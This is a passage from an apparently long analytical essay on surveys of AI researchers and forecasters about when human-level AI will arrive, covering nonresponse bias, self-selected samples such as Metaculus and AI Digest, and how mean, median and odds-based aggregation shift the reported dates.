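That table, however, is not good evidence that thinking about AI goes with concern about it, because at least some of its figures must be wrong. It reports that 71% of the people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Another table in the same paper gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. The figures also conflict with the overall result that 38% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. People who had thought a lot or little would make up almost all of that 38%, leaving almost nobody from the roughly 970 who had thought a moderate amount. The count behind the 40% may also be wrong.

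Grace's strongest evidence is a comparison of risk estimates. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of interest in the subject, so the 5% median does not depend on the participation of highly concerned researchers.

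This is weaker evidence about HLMI dates, for two reasons. Many respondents give round numbers, so a median extinction estimate can stay at 5% even when the sample changes considerably. Grace calculates that it would still be 5% even if as many of the least concerned people had dropped out as the completion rates allow. A mean is more sensitive, and in 2023 the mean answers to the three extinction questions were between 14% and 19%. ESPAI's HLMI date comes from an average of individual curves, so it behaves more like a mean than a median.

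The other reason is that a person's estimate of the risk need not be closely related to when they expect HLMI. A direct test would compare the HLMI dates given by people who had thought little about timing with those given by everyone else. AI Impacts has put the anonymised responses online, so anyone could run this test. It could show that enthusiasts do not account for the result, but because it would include only people who answered, it could not reveal what uninterested researchers who ignored the invitation believe.

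#### Researchers who refuse because of their views

Some researchers may stay away because they dislike surveys of this kind. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link to explain why. Twelve people did so, out of tens of thousands. Two of them wanted to prevent such research from leading to campaigns to slow AI progress and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace mentions 10% as a rough figure for the share of nonrespondents who refused because of their opinions, but thinks the share is unlikely to be that high and that the effect on the results would be small in any case.

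In an extreme case, refusals based on opinion could noticeably shift the HLMI dates. If 10% of nonrespondents refused because of their opinions, they would make up 8.5% of the people invited. If all of them gave HLMI no chance of arriving by 2047, and everyone else agreed with the respondents, the average probability for 2047 would fall from 50% to about 46%, and the date at which it reaches 50% would be at least three years later. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a researcher who opposes slowing AI down may expect HLMI quite soon. Twelve self-selected explanations are also a poor basis for any percentage.

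The checks make a large bias from highly concerned researchers unlikely, but respondents and nonrespondents could still differ in some other way. Grace suggests a better test: offer some people much more than $50 and see how the results change. If AI Impacts chose these people at random and the higher payment raised their response rate to about 50%, their HLMI dates would be much better evidence about the usual nonrespondents than any comparison of citations or job titles.

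### Other surveys of invited researchers

Several other teams have surveyed AI researchers from lists of authors or similar sources. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. O'Donovan and colleagues published a larger survey in 2025. The participation figures, as reported by Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts, are:

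| Survey | Conducted | Participants | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 of 2,652 | 20% |
| ESPAI | 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 | 17% |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 327 of 6,323 | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Published 2025 | About 4,250 | 4% |

The response rates are not strictly comparable. Michael and colleagues' rate is a share of all 6,323 language researchers they wanted to describe, while the 2023 ESPAI rate leaves out authors whose addresses AI Impacts could not find or whose emails bounced. Counting all 21,800 authors on the original list would lower the ESPAI rate from 15% to 13%.

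Grace defends the 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this size. She cites Hamilton's analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. That analysis dates from 2003, so it is an old standard for judging a 2023 survey. It also covers only response rates, which are a poor guide to the bias in any particular answer.

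Differences in how carefully the organisers checked for bias may matter more. Grace writes that O'Donovan and colleagues do not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, do not make clear how they selected the people they invited, and seem to have excluded 20% of completed surveys. Grace runs a competing survey, so this assessment is not neutral, but ESPAI's comparison of 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents is a real advantage.

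Of the other surveys, Zhang and colleagues' is the most useful for timelines because they also asked when human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. But AI Impacts warns that they changed the definition of HLMI, along with many other questions, so their dates are not directly comparable with ESPAI's. Their median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, compared with 5% in ESPAI. Their survey had the higher response rate, so one would expect this difference if concerned researchers were overrepresented in ESPAI, but the changes in wording could equally explain it.

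Michael and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed with statements about AI, not when they expected AGI. For example, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result cannot be converted into a timeline, but it suggests that some researchers whom AI Impacts did not recruit are seriously concerned about AI.

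In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed either the 2016 ESPAI or the survey by Zhang and colleagues, to compare the same people's answers over time. Such a panel can separate changes of opinion from changes in who answers if most of its members respond again, but it cannot remove any bias in who first agreed to take part.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 prominent researchers, including people at the leading AI companies, whom ESPAI may well underrepresent. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about timelines. Such a small, prominent group cannot provide a date for the whole field. The interviewers also worked at a training programme for AI safety research, so the charge that sympathetic people are more likely to take part applies to these interviews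 too.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In ESPAI 2023, about 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may well have become more worried in the three years between the surveys, as AI advanced very quickly. But the two questions differ, and a survey known to be about slowing AI would give worried researchers a stronger reason to answer than an invitation to discuss "the future of AI progress".

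## Samples of people who seek out AGI forecasting

Unlike ESPAI, a forecasting website or an open online survey has no list of invited people, so it has no response rate. The organisers know how many people took part, but it is unclear whether to divide that by the number who opened the page, who have an account, or who follow AI closely enough to have a view, and nobody knows the size of the broader groups.

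Without a list of the population, nobody can repeat the checks described for ESPAI, such as looking up a sample of people who did not take part or sending them reminders. The worst-case limits also become so wide that they are almost useless. Suppose 1,900 volunteers came from a population of a million people who follow AI (an invented figure), and half of the volunteers expected AGI by some date. The share of the whole population that expects it by then could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%.

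### Whose forecasts Metaculus displays

Metaculus publishes little about who its forecasters are. In its FAQ, it describes the community as "often inspired by altruistic causes". The site's six main topics include AI and effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a leading concern. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the site, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety. This makes it plausible that the site attracts people who care about AI, but it is evidence about the site rather than its forecasters.

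In 2023 a Metaculus employee posting as christian on an effective altruism forum announced the site's first user survey in nearly three years and promised to share the results. Metaculus appears not to have published them. The respondents would have been people who chose to take the survey from among those who had already chosen to use the site, and some would have been recruited on that forum.

In mid-2026, Metaculus showed a combined estimate of 1% that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, which suggests that people who fear AI don't dominate its community. But fewer than a tenth as many people answered this question as answered the one about AGI's date, and forecasters could not be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

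Metaculus does not give all forecasters equal weight in the AGI date it displays either. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. If all 1,900 or so forecasts on the AGI question were still active, the newest 190 would have about 90% of the weight, and the newest 60 about half. Forecasts also expire after 10% of a question's lifetime (three years for a question that stays open for 30) unless the forecaster renews them or changes this setting.

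Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts so that its estimate responds to big changes in opinion. This adds a second source of self-selection to comparisons between communities, because the displayed date mostly reflects the people who forecast or updated most recently, and they may follow AI news more closely than the rest. The date can therefore change because different people are paying attention. The estimate moved from 2033 in February 2026, as 80,000 Hours reported, to November 2030 on the mid-2026 list, but these two dates alone do not show how many forecasters changed their minds.

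Forecasters can also normally see the current estimate before they enter their own, so the forecasts on a question that has been open for years are not independent opinions. Metaculus hides the estimate when a question first opens to keep early forecasts from influencing later ones too much.

### The public surveys for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked volunteers to forecast AI developments in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. AI Digest recruited most of the 421 participants through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Of all participants, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% had more than five years of it.

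Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, earlier than the 2047 date from ESPAI 2023. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, while 38% of ESPAI respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Epoch AI considers this combination of views fairly common within the AI safety community.

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all. AI had advanced for more than a year since ESPAI 2023, and the definition is uncertain. Epoch AI quotes the ESPAI wording, which covers every task and seems to include physical work. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same question as covering only cognitive tasks, which would be easier to achieve.

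A self-selected sample can still forecast accurately, and here the outcomes are known:

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
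| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first six rows measure AI progress, and the median forecast was too low on five of them, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. These people probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else, but overall they did not overestimate it. They did overestimate how worried the public would become.

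The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because two errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after. A different mix of early and late participants would have made the combined median less accurate.

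Survey participants who expected HLMI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later had 0.059, a negligible difference given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The survey therefore gives little support for what the AI Futures Project calls a naive reading, that HLMI is on track for 2030 because the benchmark forecasts were about right. If people with early and late HLMI dates forecast benchmarks equally well, a year of benchmark results cannot show whose HLMI date is better. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about HLMI, because some of them think benchmark scores are a poor guide to how close it is.

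Participants could also skip questions. About 380 answered the one on RE-Bench, but only 317 answered the one on revenue. Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and fewer than half did. These ranges contained the outcome 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue. Participants who gave no range may have done worse on SWE-bench Verified, since people who volunteer a range have probably thought harder about their uncertainty.

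The 2026 survey closed on 25 January 2026. The AI Futures Project promoted it on its blog by inviting readers to compete with its staff, several of whom had placed well in 2025. The organisers do not appear to have published who answered or what HLMI dates respondents gave. When they do, any change in the median since 2025 could reflect both changes of opinion and changes in who took part. Comparing only the people who answered both rounds would separate the two.

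### Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013

Conference participants fall between website volunteers and researchers on an author list. Organisers know who attended and can calculate a response rate, but people chose to attend because of the topic. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed two groups of conference participants and two other groups. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is a lower bar than ESPAI's HLMI. Müller and Bostrom reposted the paper in August 2025, but its data are from 2012 and 2013.

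| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median 50% year | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
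| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

Response rates were higher among people with a closer connection to the organisers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and they announced the survey in person at the AGI meeting. They assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them. They also told the highly cited authors in their letter that they wanted the results for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so the letter revealed more about the organisers' concerns than ESPAI's invitation did.

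These unequal response rates pulled the overall median towards the AGI group's. People from the AGI conferences were 20% of those invited but gave 42% of the responses, and their median of 2040 is also the overall median. The other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. The average of the four medians, weighted by the number of people invited, is about 2048. Müller and Bostrom also counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both, so the 170 responses may have come from fewer than 170 people.

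The ten-year gap between the median dates of the AGI group and the highly cited authors is in the expected direction, since people who attend a conference on building AGI presumably think it feasible. But it is weak evidence of the size of any difference. With 29 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 9th earliest date to the 21st. The gap also depends on comparing medians, since the means were almost the same, at 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the highly cited authors. The means are not a better summary, because a few extremely late dates dominate both. Only the AGI group had a response rate above one half, so only its median can be bounded without assumptions about the people who did not respond.

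Müller and Bostrom worried that people who think human-level AI is unlikely or a confused idea would not respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing AI who gave a keynote at the 2011 conference, told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 nonrespondents at random from the philosophy conference and the highly cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The respondent from the philosophy conference gave a date decades later than that group's median but somewhat earlier than its mean. The two highly cited authors gave dates about 25 years before their group's median.

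Müller and Bostrom found no support in these replies for the idea that nonrespondents expect later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was very small. The larger problem is that 25 of the 28 still did not answer, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view of the survey was probably among them. Seven strong sceptics did respond, saying that the chance would never reach 50%, but Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages.

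The survey also shows that groups more concerned about AI do not always expect AGI much sooner. The philosophy group's median date was within two years of the medians for the two technical groups, but its average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was two to three times as high. A sample can therefore overrepresent worried people without its median date being much too early.

A vote at a different conference gave a very different result. Müller and Bostrom obtained unpublished votes from a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College that marked 50 years of AI research and brought together many prominent researchers. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 100 of the 123 voters chose either "more than 50 years" or "never". The results aren't directly comparable with those from the AGI conferences, because the Dartmouth question was more demanding and the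 vote took place six years earlier. Neither the Dartmouth meeting nor the AGI conferences could be treated as representative of AI researchers in general.

### Public predictions and optimism about AI

Before large surveys existed, most evidence about AI timelines came from people who had chosen to publish a prediction. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why such predictions would be earlier than what people generally believe. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer alarming claims.

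Record-keeping can produce the same error. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others may have no reason to. Anyone who collects predictions from these books will find five dates with a median around 2025, although the median for all ten authors is around 2050. An early version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of predictions had a related flaw. Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor bet against him, but the collection recorded the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil and included no prediction for Kapor.

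Surveys should suffer less from this problem because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts found that dates from several surveys were zero to two decades later than those predicted by similar groups in the institute's collection. It called the comparison "rough and non-rigorous" and made little effort to control for other differences. It puts the typical difference at about a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another. The evidence is old and based on few predictions, so it mainly supports the direction of the effect.

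AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* considers another effect, in which people who are already optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic researchers are more likely to work on AGI. In the same collection, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The gap between AI researchers and other people was several decades. But the statements since 2000 came from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. Müller and Bostrom found a gap of ten years between AGI conference participants and highly cited authors, about half the gap between AGI and other AI researchers. One might expect a smaller gap if surveys remove some of the publication effect, but neither number is precise enough to confirm this.

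AI Impacts argues that selection bias is probably no larger than these gaps, because most other plausible causes, such as wishful thinking, would also make the more optimistic group's dates earlier. This argument holds only if expertise does not make dates later. If working on AGI taught people about obstacles and moved their dates ten years later, a 20-year gap would imply a 30-year selection effect. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could make dates earlier or later, and that it cannot rule out expertise as the explanation for the gaps.

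It also argues that most of the bias is in the smaller, selected group. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the average timeline of the 140 who joined the community was about ten years below the overall mean of 26 years, while that of the 860 who did not join was only about two years above it.

### Whether early dates are a cause or a result of working on AI risk

People who work on AI risk may expect AGI early because that belief led them into the field. Their dates would then mostly reflect what they thought before they became experts, though the dates could still be right. Or they may have formed the belief afterwards, by studying the evidence more closely than other people have, in which case their early dates would deserve extra weight.

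Todd found that AI experts underestimated recent progress somewhat less than superforecasters and the public did. This could be because studying AI improves people's forecasts, or because optimists are more likely to enter AI and progress then happened to be fast. A finding that people with more experience in AI safety expect AGI sooner would also be ambiguous, because those who study the question and conclude that AGI is far away may leave the field.

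The before-and-after comparison described earlier, with a similar group who stayed out, would separate the explanations. Suppose people about to enter AI safety expect AGI in 18 years, while similar people who never enter expect it in 28. Three years later, those who entered expect it in 12 years and the others in 24. Ten years of the final 12-year gap would have existed before anyone joined, and two would have appeared afterwards. Those two years could come from colleagues' influence instead of study. To tell these apart, researchers could randomly assign some people outside the field to study the arguments and evidence.

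No published dataset appears to contain AGI dates that people gave before they entered the field. The nearest equivalents follow people who were already taking part in a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the first and eighth rounds of its panel using only participants who had completed both. Among these experts, the share who thought AI was most likely to be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. A change in who answered cannot explain this rise, but the rise does not show why people in one field differ from those in another. Metaculus could compare each person's first AGI forecast with their later ones, although many of its forecasters were probably interested in AI before they joined.

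Training programmes for AI safety researchers are better placed to collect the missing data. They could ask all applicants when they expect AGI, then ask both the admitted and the rejected again a few years later. Applicants just above and just below the bar for admission should be fairly similar at the start, so if the admitted group came to expect AGI much sooner than the rejected group, entering the field would be a likely cause.

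## How combining individual forecasts moves a group's date

Even if every member of a community answered a survey, analysts would still have to combine hundreds of forecasts into one date. The standard methods for doing this can give quite different dates from the same answers, so two published dates may differ only because analysts used different methods.

### Four ways to combine forecasts

Suppose a group has *n* members. Let *F*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that member *i* gives to AGI arriving by year *t*, and let *T*ᵢ(*p*) be the year in which that member's probability reaches *p*. An analyst can fix a year and combine the probabilities, or fix a probability and combine the years:

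| Method | Formula for the group |
|---|---|
| Mean aggregation | *F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) ÷ *n* |
| Median aggregation | *F*(*t*) = the middle value of *F*₁(*t*), …, *F*ₙ(*t*) |
| Averaging years | *T*(*p*) = (*T*₁(*p*) + … + *T*ₙ(*p*)) ÷ *n* |
| Geometric mean of odds | *O*(*t*) = (*O*₁(*t*) × … × *O*ₙ(*t*))^(1/*n*) |

In the last row, *O*ᵢ(*t*) stands for the member's odds, *F*ᵢ(*t*) ÷ (1 − *F*ᵢ(*t*)), so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. The analyst divides the group's odds, *O*, by 1 + *O* to turn them back into a probability.

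The methods differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. When a group of 100 averages its members' probabilities of AGI by a given year, one member's change from 1% to 0.01% lowers the average by only a hundredth of a percentage point, even though that member now considers AGI by that year a hundred times less likely. The median depends only on which side of the middle a forecast falls, however extreme it is. Averaging the number of years until AGI is very sensitive to late dates. If one member of the same group answers 10,000 years instead of 50, the average rises by almost 100 years.

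The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), illustrates this with two forecasters. If they give 1% and 10%, their mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds then corresponds to about 1%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who says 0.1% has good reasons, and a drawback if that person is overconfident.

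A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the odds method return 0% for the whole group, and a single forecast of 100% makes it return 100%. If a group contains both, the result is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents did give 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could apply the method only after replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones. He considers this unsuitable for a headline result because the choice of replacement values is subjective and changes the outcome enormously. He also found that, on the ESPAI data, mean aggregation is roughly equivalent to using the odds method after raising every forecast below 10% to 10% and lowering every forecast above 90% to 90%.

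### An example with five forecasters

Four invented groups of five people show how much the method can matter. Each person gives a probability that AGI will arrive by 2040:

| Group | Members' probabilities (%) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| B | 5, 10, 30, 90, 95 | 46 | 30 | 46 |
| C | 1, 5, 20, 80, 94 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| D | 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

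Groups A and B have the same median but means 16 points apart, while groups C and D have the same mean but medians 20 points apart. The method can even change which group appears more confident of AGI by 2040. Group C's mean is ten points higher than group A's, but its median is ten points lower, and the odds method shows practically no difference between them.

These comparisons all use the same method for both groups. Suppose instead that two communities both have exactly the beliefs of group C, but one survey reports the mean and the other reports the median. Readers will see probabilities of 40% and 20%, and may attribute the difference to the communities' expertise or incentives. Mixing the two methods can also hide a disagreement. Group C's mean and group D's median are both 40%, although nobody in group C gives a probability near 40%.

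A group needs plenty of members near the middle for its median to stay stable when a few unusual respondents join. People often prefer medians for this stability. If a sixth person who says 95% joins group D, the mean rises from 40% to 49%, while the median rises only from 40% to 40.5%. If the same person joins group C, the mean again rises to 49%, but the median jumps from 20% to 50%, because nobody in the group is between 20% and 80%. The effect of recruiting a few enthusiasts therefore depends on whether one uses the mean or the median and on how opinions within the group are distributed.

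Some real groups are divided much like group C. When Adamczewski plotted ESPAI respondents' probabilities for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Opinions on HLMI were less polarised.

The choice of method makes little difference to the probabilities of Samotsvety's eight forecasters. Their combined probability of AGI by 2050 is 63% by the mean, 65% by the median and 63% by the geometric mean of odds. The methods give similar results because none of the forecasters gave an extreme probability, below 20% or above 93%, for any of the three years in the survey. The choice affects the date more. The mean of the years by which they think AGI is 50% likely is 2041, but the median is 2038, because two members answered 2050 and 2060 and the other six answered between 2034 and 2039.

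### Medians, averages and the answer "never"

The median gives the same curve whether an analyst combines probabilities or years. If five people's probabilities all rise steadily over time, the median probability for 2040 is at least 50% exactly when three or more of them give AGI by 2040 at least a 50% chance. Those people each reach 50% in 2040 or earlier, so this is also exactly when the median year for reaching 50% is 2040 or earlier. The same holds for any year, any probability and any odd number of people.

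Adamczewski noticed this property in the ESPAI data and suspected it was a theorem. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, a paper on combining expert judgments, shows that it holds under certain conditions. It can fail slightly in a group with an even number of members, because the median is then usually calculated by averaging the two middle values, and averaging two probabilities does not give the same curve as averaging two years.

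Averaging probabilities and averaging dates can give very different results, because a probability cannot exceed 100% but a date can be arbitrarily late, and some people think AGI will never arrive. If four members of a group reach 50% in 10, 15, 20 and 30 years and the fifth says "never", the group has no mean date. Its median is still 20 years, because "never" counts as later than every date. The group has no median date only if half or more of its members say "never".

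Grace and colleagues had to deal with such answers in ESPAI. Where respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, they entered 100,000,000 years. Adamczewski lists the mean and median of the raw answers to the questions that fixed the probability and asked for the number of years:

| Event and probability | Mean answer (years) | Median answer (years) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 41 | 5 |
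| HLMI, 50% | 1,310 | 20 |
| HLMI, 90% | 457,000 | 50 |
| FAOL, 50% | 784,000 | 70 |

Roughly 390 people answered the FAOL question in this format, so three answers of "never" would be enough to give a mean of nearly 800,000 years. If Grace and colleagues had counted each "never" as a billion years instead of 100 million, the mean would be about ten times as large. A few very large finite answers can also distort the mean. The mean for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, which must come from such answers, because a single "never" would have pushed it above 100,000 years.

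None of this affects the published HLMI date of 2047, because AI Impacts averages probabilities. A person who expects HLMI in 100 million years and one who expects it in a billion both contribute a probability of practically zero for any year this century. So Grace and colleagues report that the number they chose barely affected their results.

Under mean aggregation, people who say "never" limit how high the group's probability can go. If 10% of a group are certain that AGI will never come, the group's probability can't exceed 90%, and it reaches 50% only when the remaining members average about 56%.

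Some analysts leave out answers of "never", as Müller and Bostrom did with the seven strong sceptics in their survey. This removes the people with the latest expectations, so it can only make the group's date earlier or leave it unchanged. The published average of 2164 for Samotsvety's 90% year covers only the six forecasters who gave one. If we count the two missing answers as later than any date and take the median of all eight, the 90% year becomes 2225.

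Samotsvety also published a geometric mean of the years. This reduced the influence of very late dates only slightly, because the team applied it to calendar years, and 2250 is only about 8% larger than 2075. The resulting 90% year is 2163, one year earlier than the ordinary average. Had the team counted years from 2023, the geometric mean of the same six answers would have been 120 years, or 2143.

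### How ESPAI turns three answers into a curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to the three pairs. This is a family of smooth curves that start at 0% and climb towards 100%, with one adjustable number for the curve's shape and another for its scale. A computer chooses the two numbers that minimise

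(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

where each *p* is a probability from the respondent's answers and *q* is the fitted curve's probability for the same year. AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves at each year, giving equal weight to the two question formats. The date of 2047 is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. It is neither the average nor the median of the years in which individual respondents reach 50%.

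One format produced answers in years and the other in probabilities, so AI Impacts could not average the raw answers together. The fitted curves let it combine them. But the gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match three answers exactly. Adamczewski found that when the curve could not fit all three, it often matched two and missed the third. In the examples he examined, the missed answer was always the one at 10% or 90%.

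One respondent, for instance, gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The squared error depends only on the difference of ten percentage points between these probabilities, although their odds differ by a factor of several hundred. Adamczewski judged the fits to be extremely poor for more than 15% of the data.

He tried several remedies, such as measuring the error in a way that penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, and using different families of curves, including "flexible" ones of his own design that pass through all three points. None of them changed the group's curve by more than a small amount. He is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but describes their numerical impact as minimal because most of the original fits were acceptable.

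The raw answers support this. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance of HLMI, on average, at 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between these two points reaches 50% after about 35 years. The average of the same people's fitted curves reaches 50% after 34 years, so fitting the curves changed the date by about one year.

The choice between mean and median has a larger effect, and the raw answers show this too, without any fitted curves:

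| Event and horizon | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

For FAOL within 50 years, the mean probability is two and a half times the median. The mean is higher in every row because most people give low probabilities and a minority give high ones. In later years the median is higher, because most people then consider the event very likely and a minority of sceptics lower the mean. Adamczewski found this crossover for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. The median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so it is always steeper and makes the group look more certain about when the event will happen.

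### What moved the date from 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski's preferred analysis gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI forecast reaches the same probabilities in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Adamczewski used the median instead of the mean, and he also merged the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL, giving the two questions equal weight. The merging accounts for nearly all of the 26-year difference at the 50% point.

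We can estimate the effect of merging alone from the dates he lists for the two separate questions under the published method. In 2110, the average probability is 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so a merged curve that used mean aggregation would stand at 65%. Interpolating between the other listed dates gives approximate years for the 20% and 50% points:

| Version | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
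|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, mean (estimate) | about 2036 | 2070s | after 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% year for FAOL is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues report, which does not affect the comparison much.)

Merging the questions moves the 50% year from 2047 to the 2070s, even if the analyst keeps the mean. Switching to the median then leaves the 50% year in the 2070s but has a large effect at both ends, moving the 20% year about 12 years later and the 80% year from some time after 2110 to 2103. The last row also uses the flexible curves, but they have little effect.

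Making the changes in the opposite order leads to the same conclusion. Adamczewski says that when he analyses HLMI and FAOL separately, his method gives 50% years very similar to the published ones. The raw answers suggest that using the median instead of the average curve makes the HLMI date 3 to 6 years later, which is much less than 26 years. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median answer is 20 years, while the average curve reaches 50% after 17. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median reaches 50% after 40 years and the average curve after 34.

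The two changes need separate justifications. Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL should be merged because they are close to being two wordings of one question, and because publishing two dates lets readers pick the one they like. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the dates, and of these, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He is moderately confident that a single combined estimate is better.

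The argument for merging is weaker for comparisons between communities. Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety answered one question each, and neither question covers every occupation. Comparing their dates with a merged ESPAI date would add a difference in wording to any existing differences. A merged date is better suited to summarising AI researchers' ESPAI answers than to measuring how far those researchers disagree with other groups.

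Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, which he calls a reasonable option. He says he chose the median only because it gives the same result in both directions. His analysis is therefore good evidence that the choice of method affects the result, especially for the 20% and 80% years, but not that the published method is wrong.

### Whether research on accuracy can settle the choice

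Researchers have tested several of these methods on questions whose answers later became known. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared averaging probabilities with averaging quantiles, which for a timeline means averaging years. They show that both methods give a combined forecast with the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower one. They also applied both methods to economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better whether averaging probabilities produced an overconfident or an underconfident forecast.

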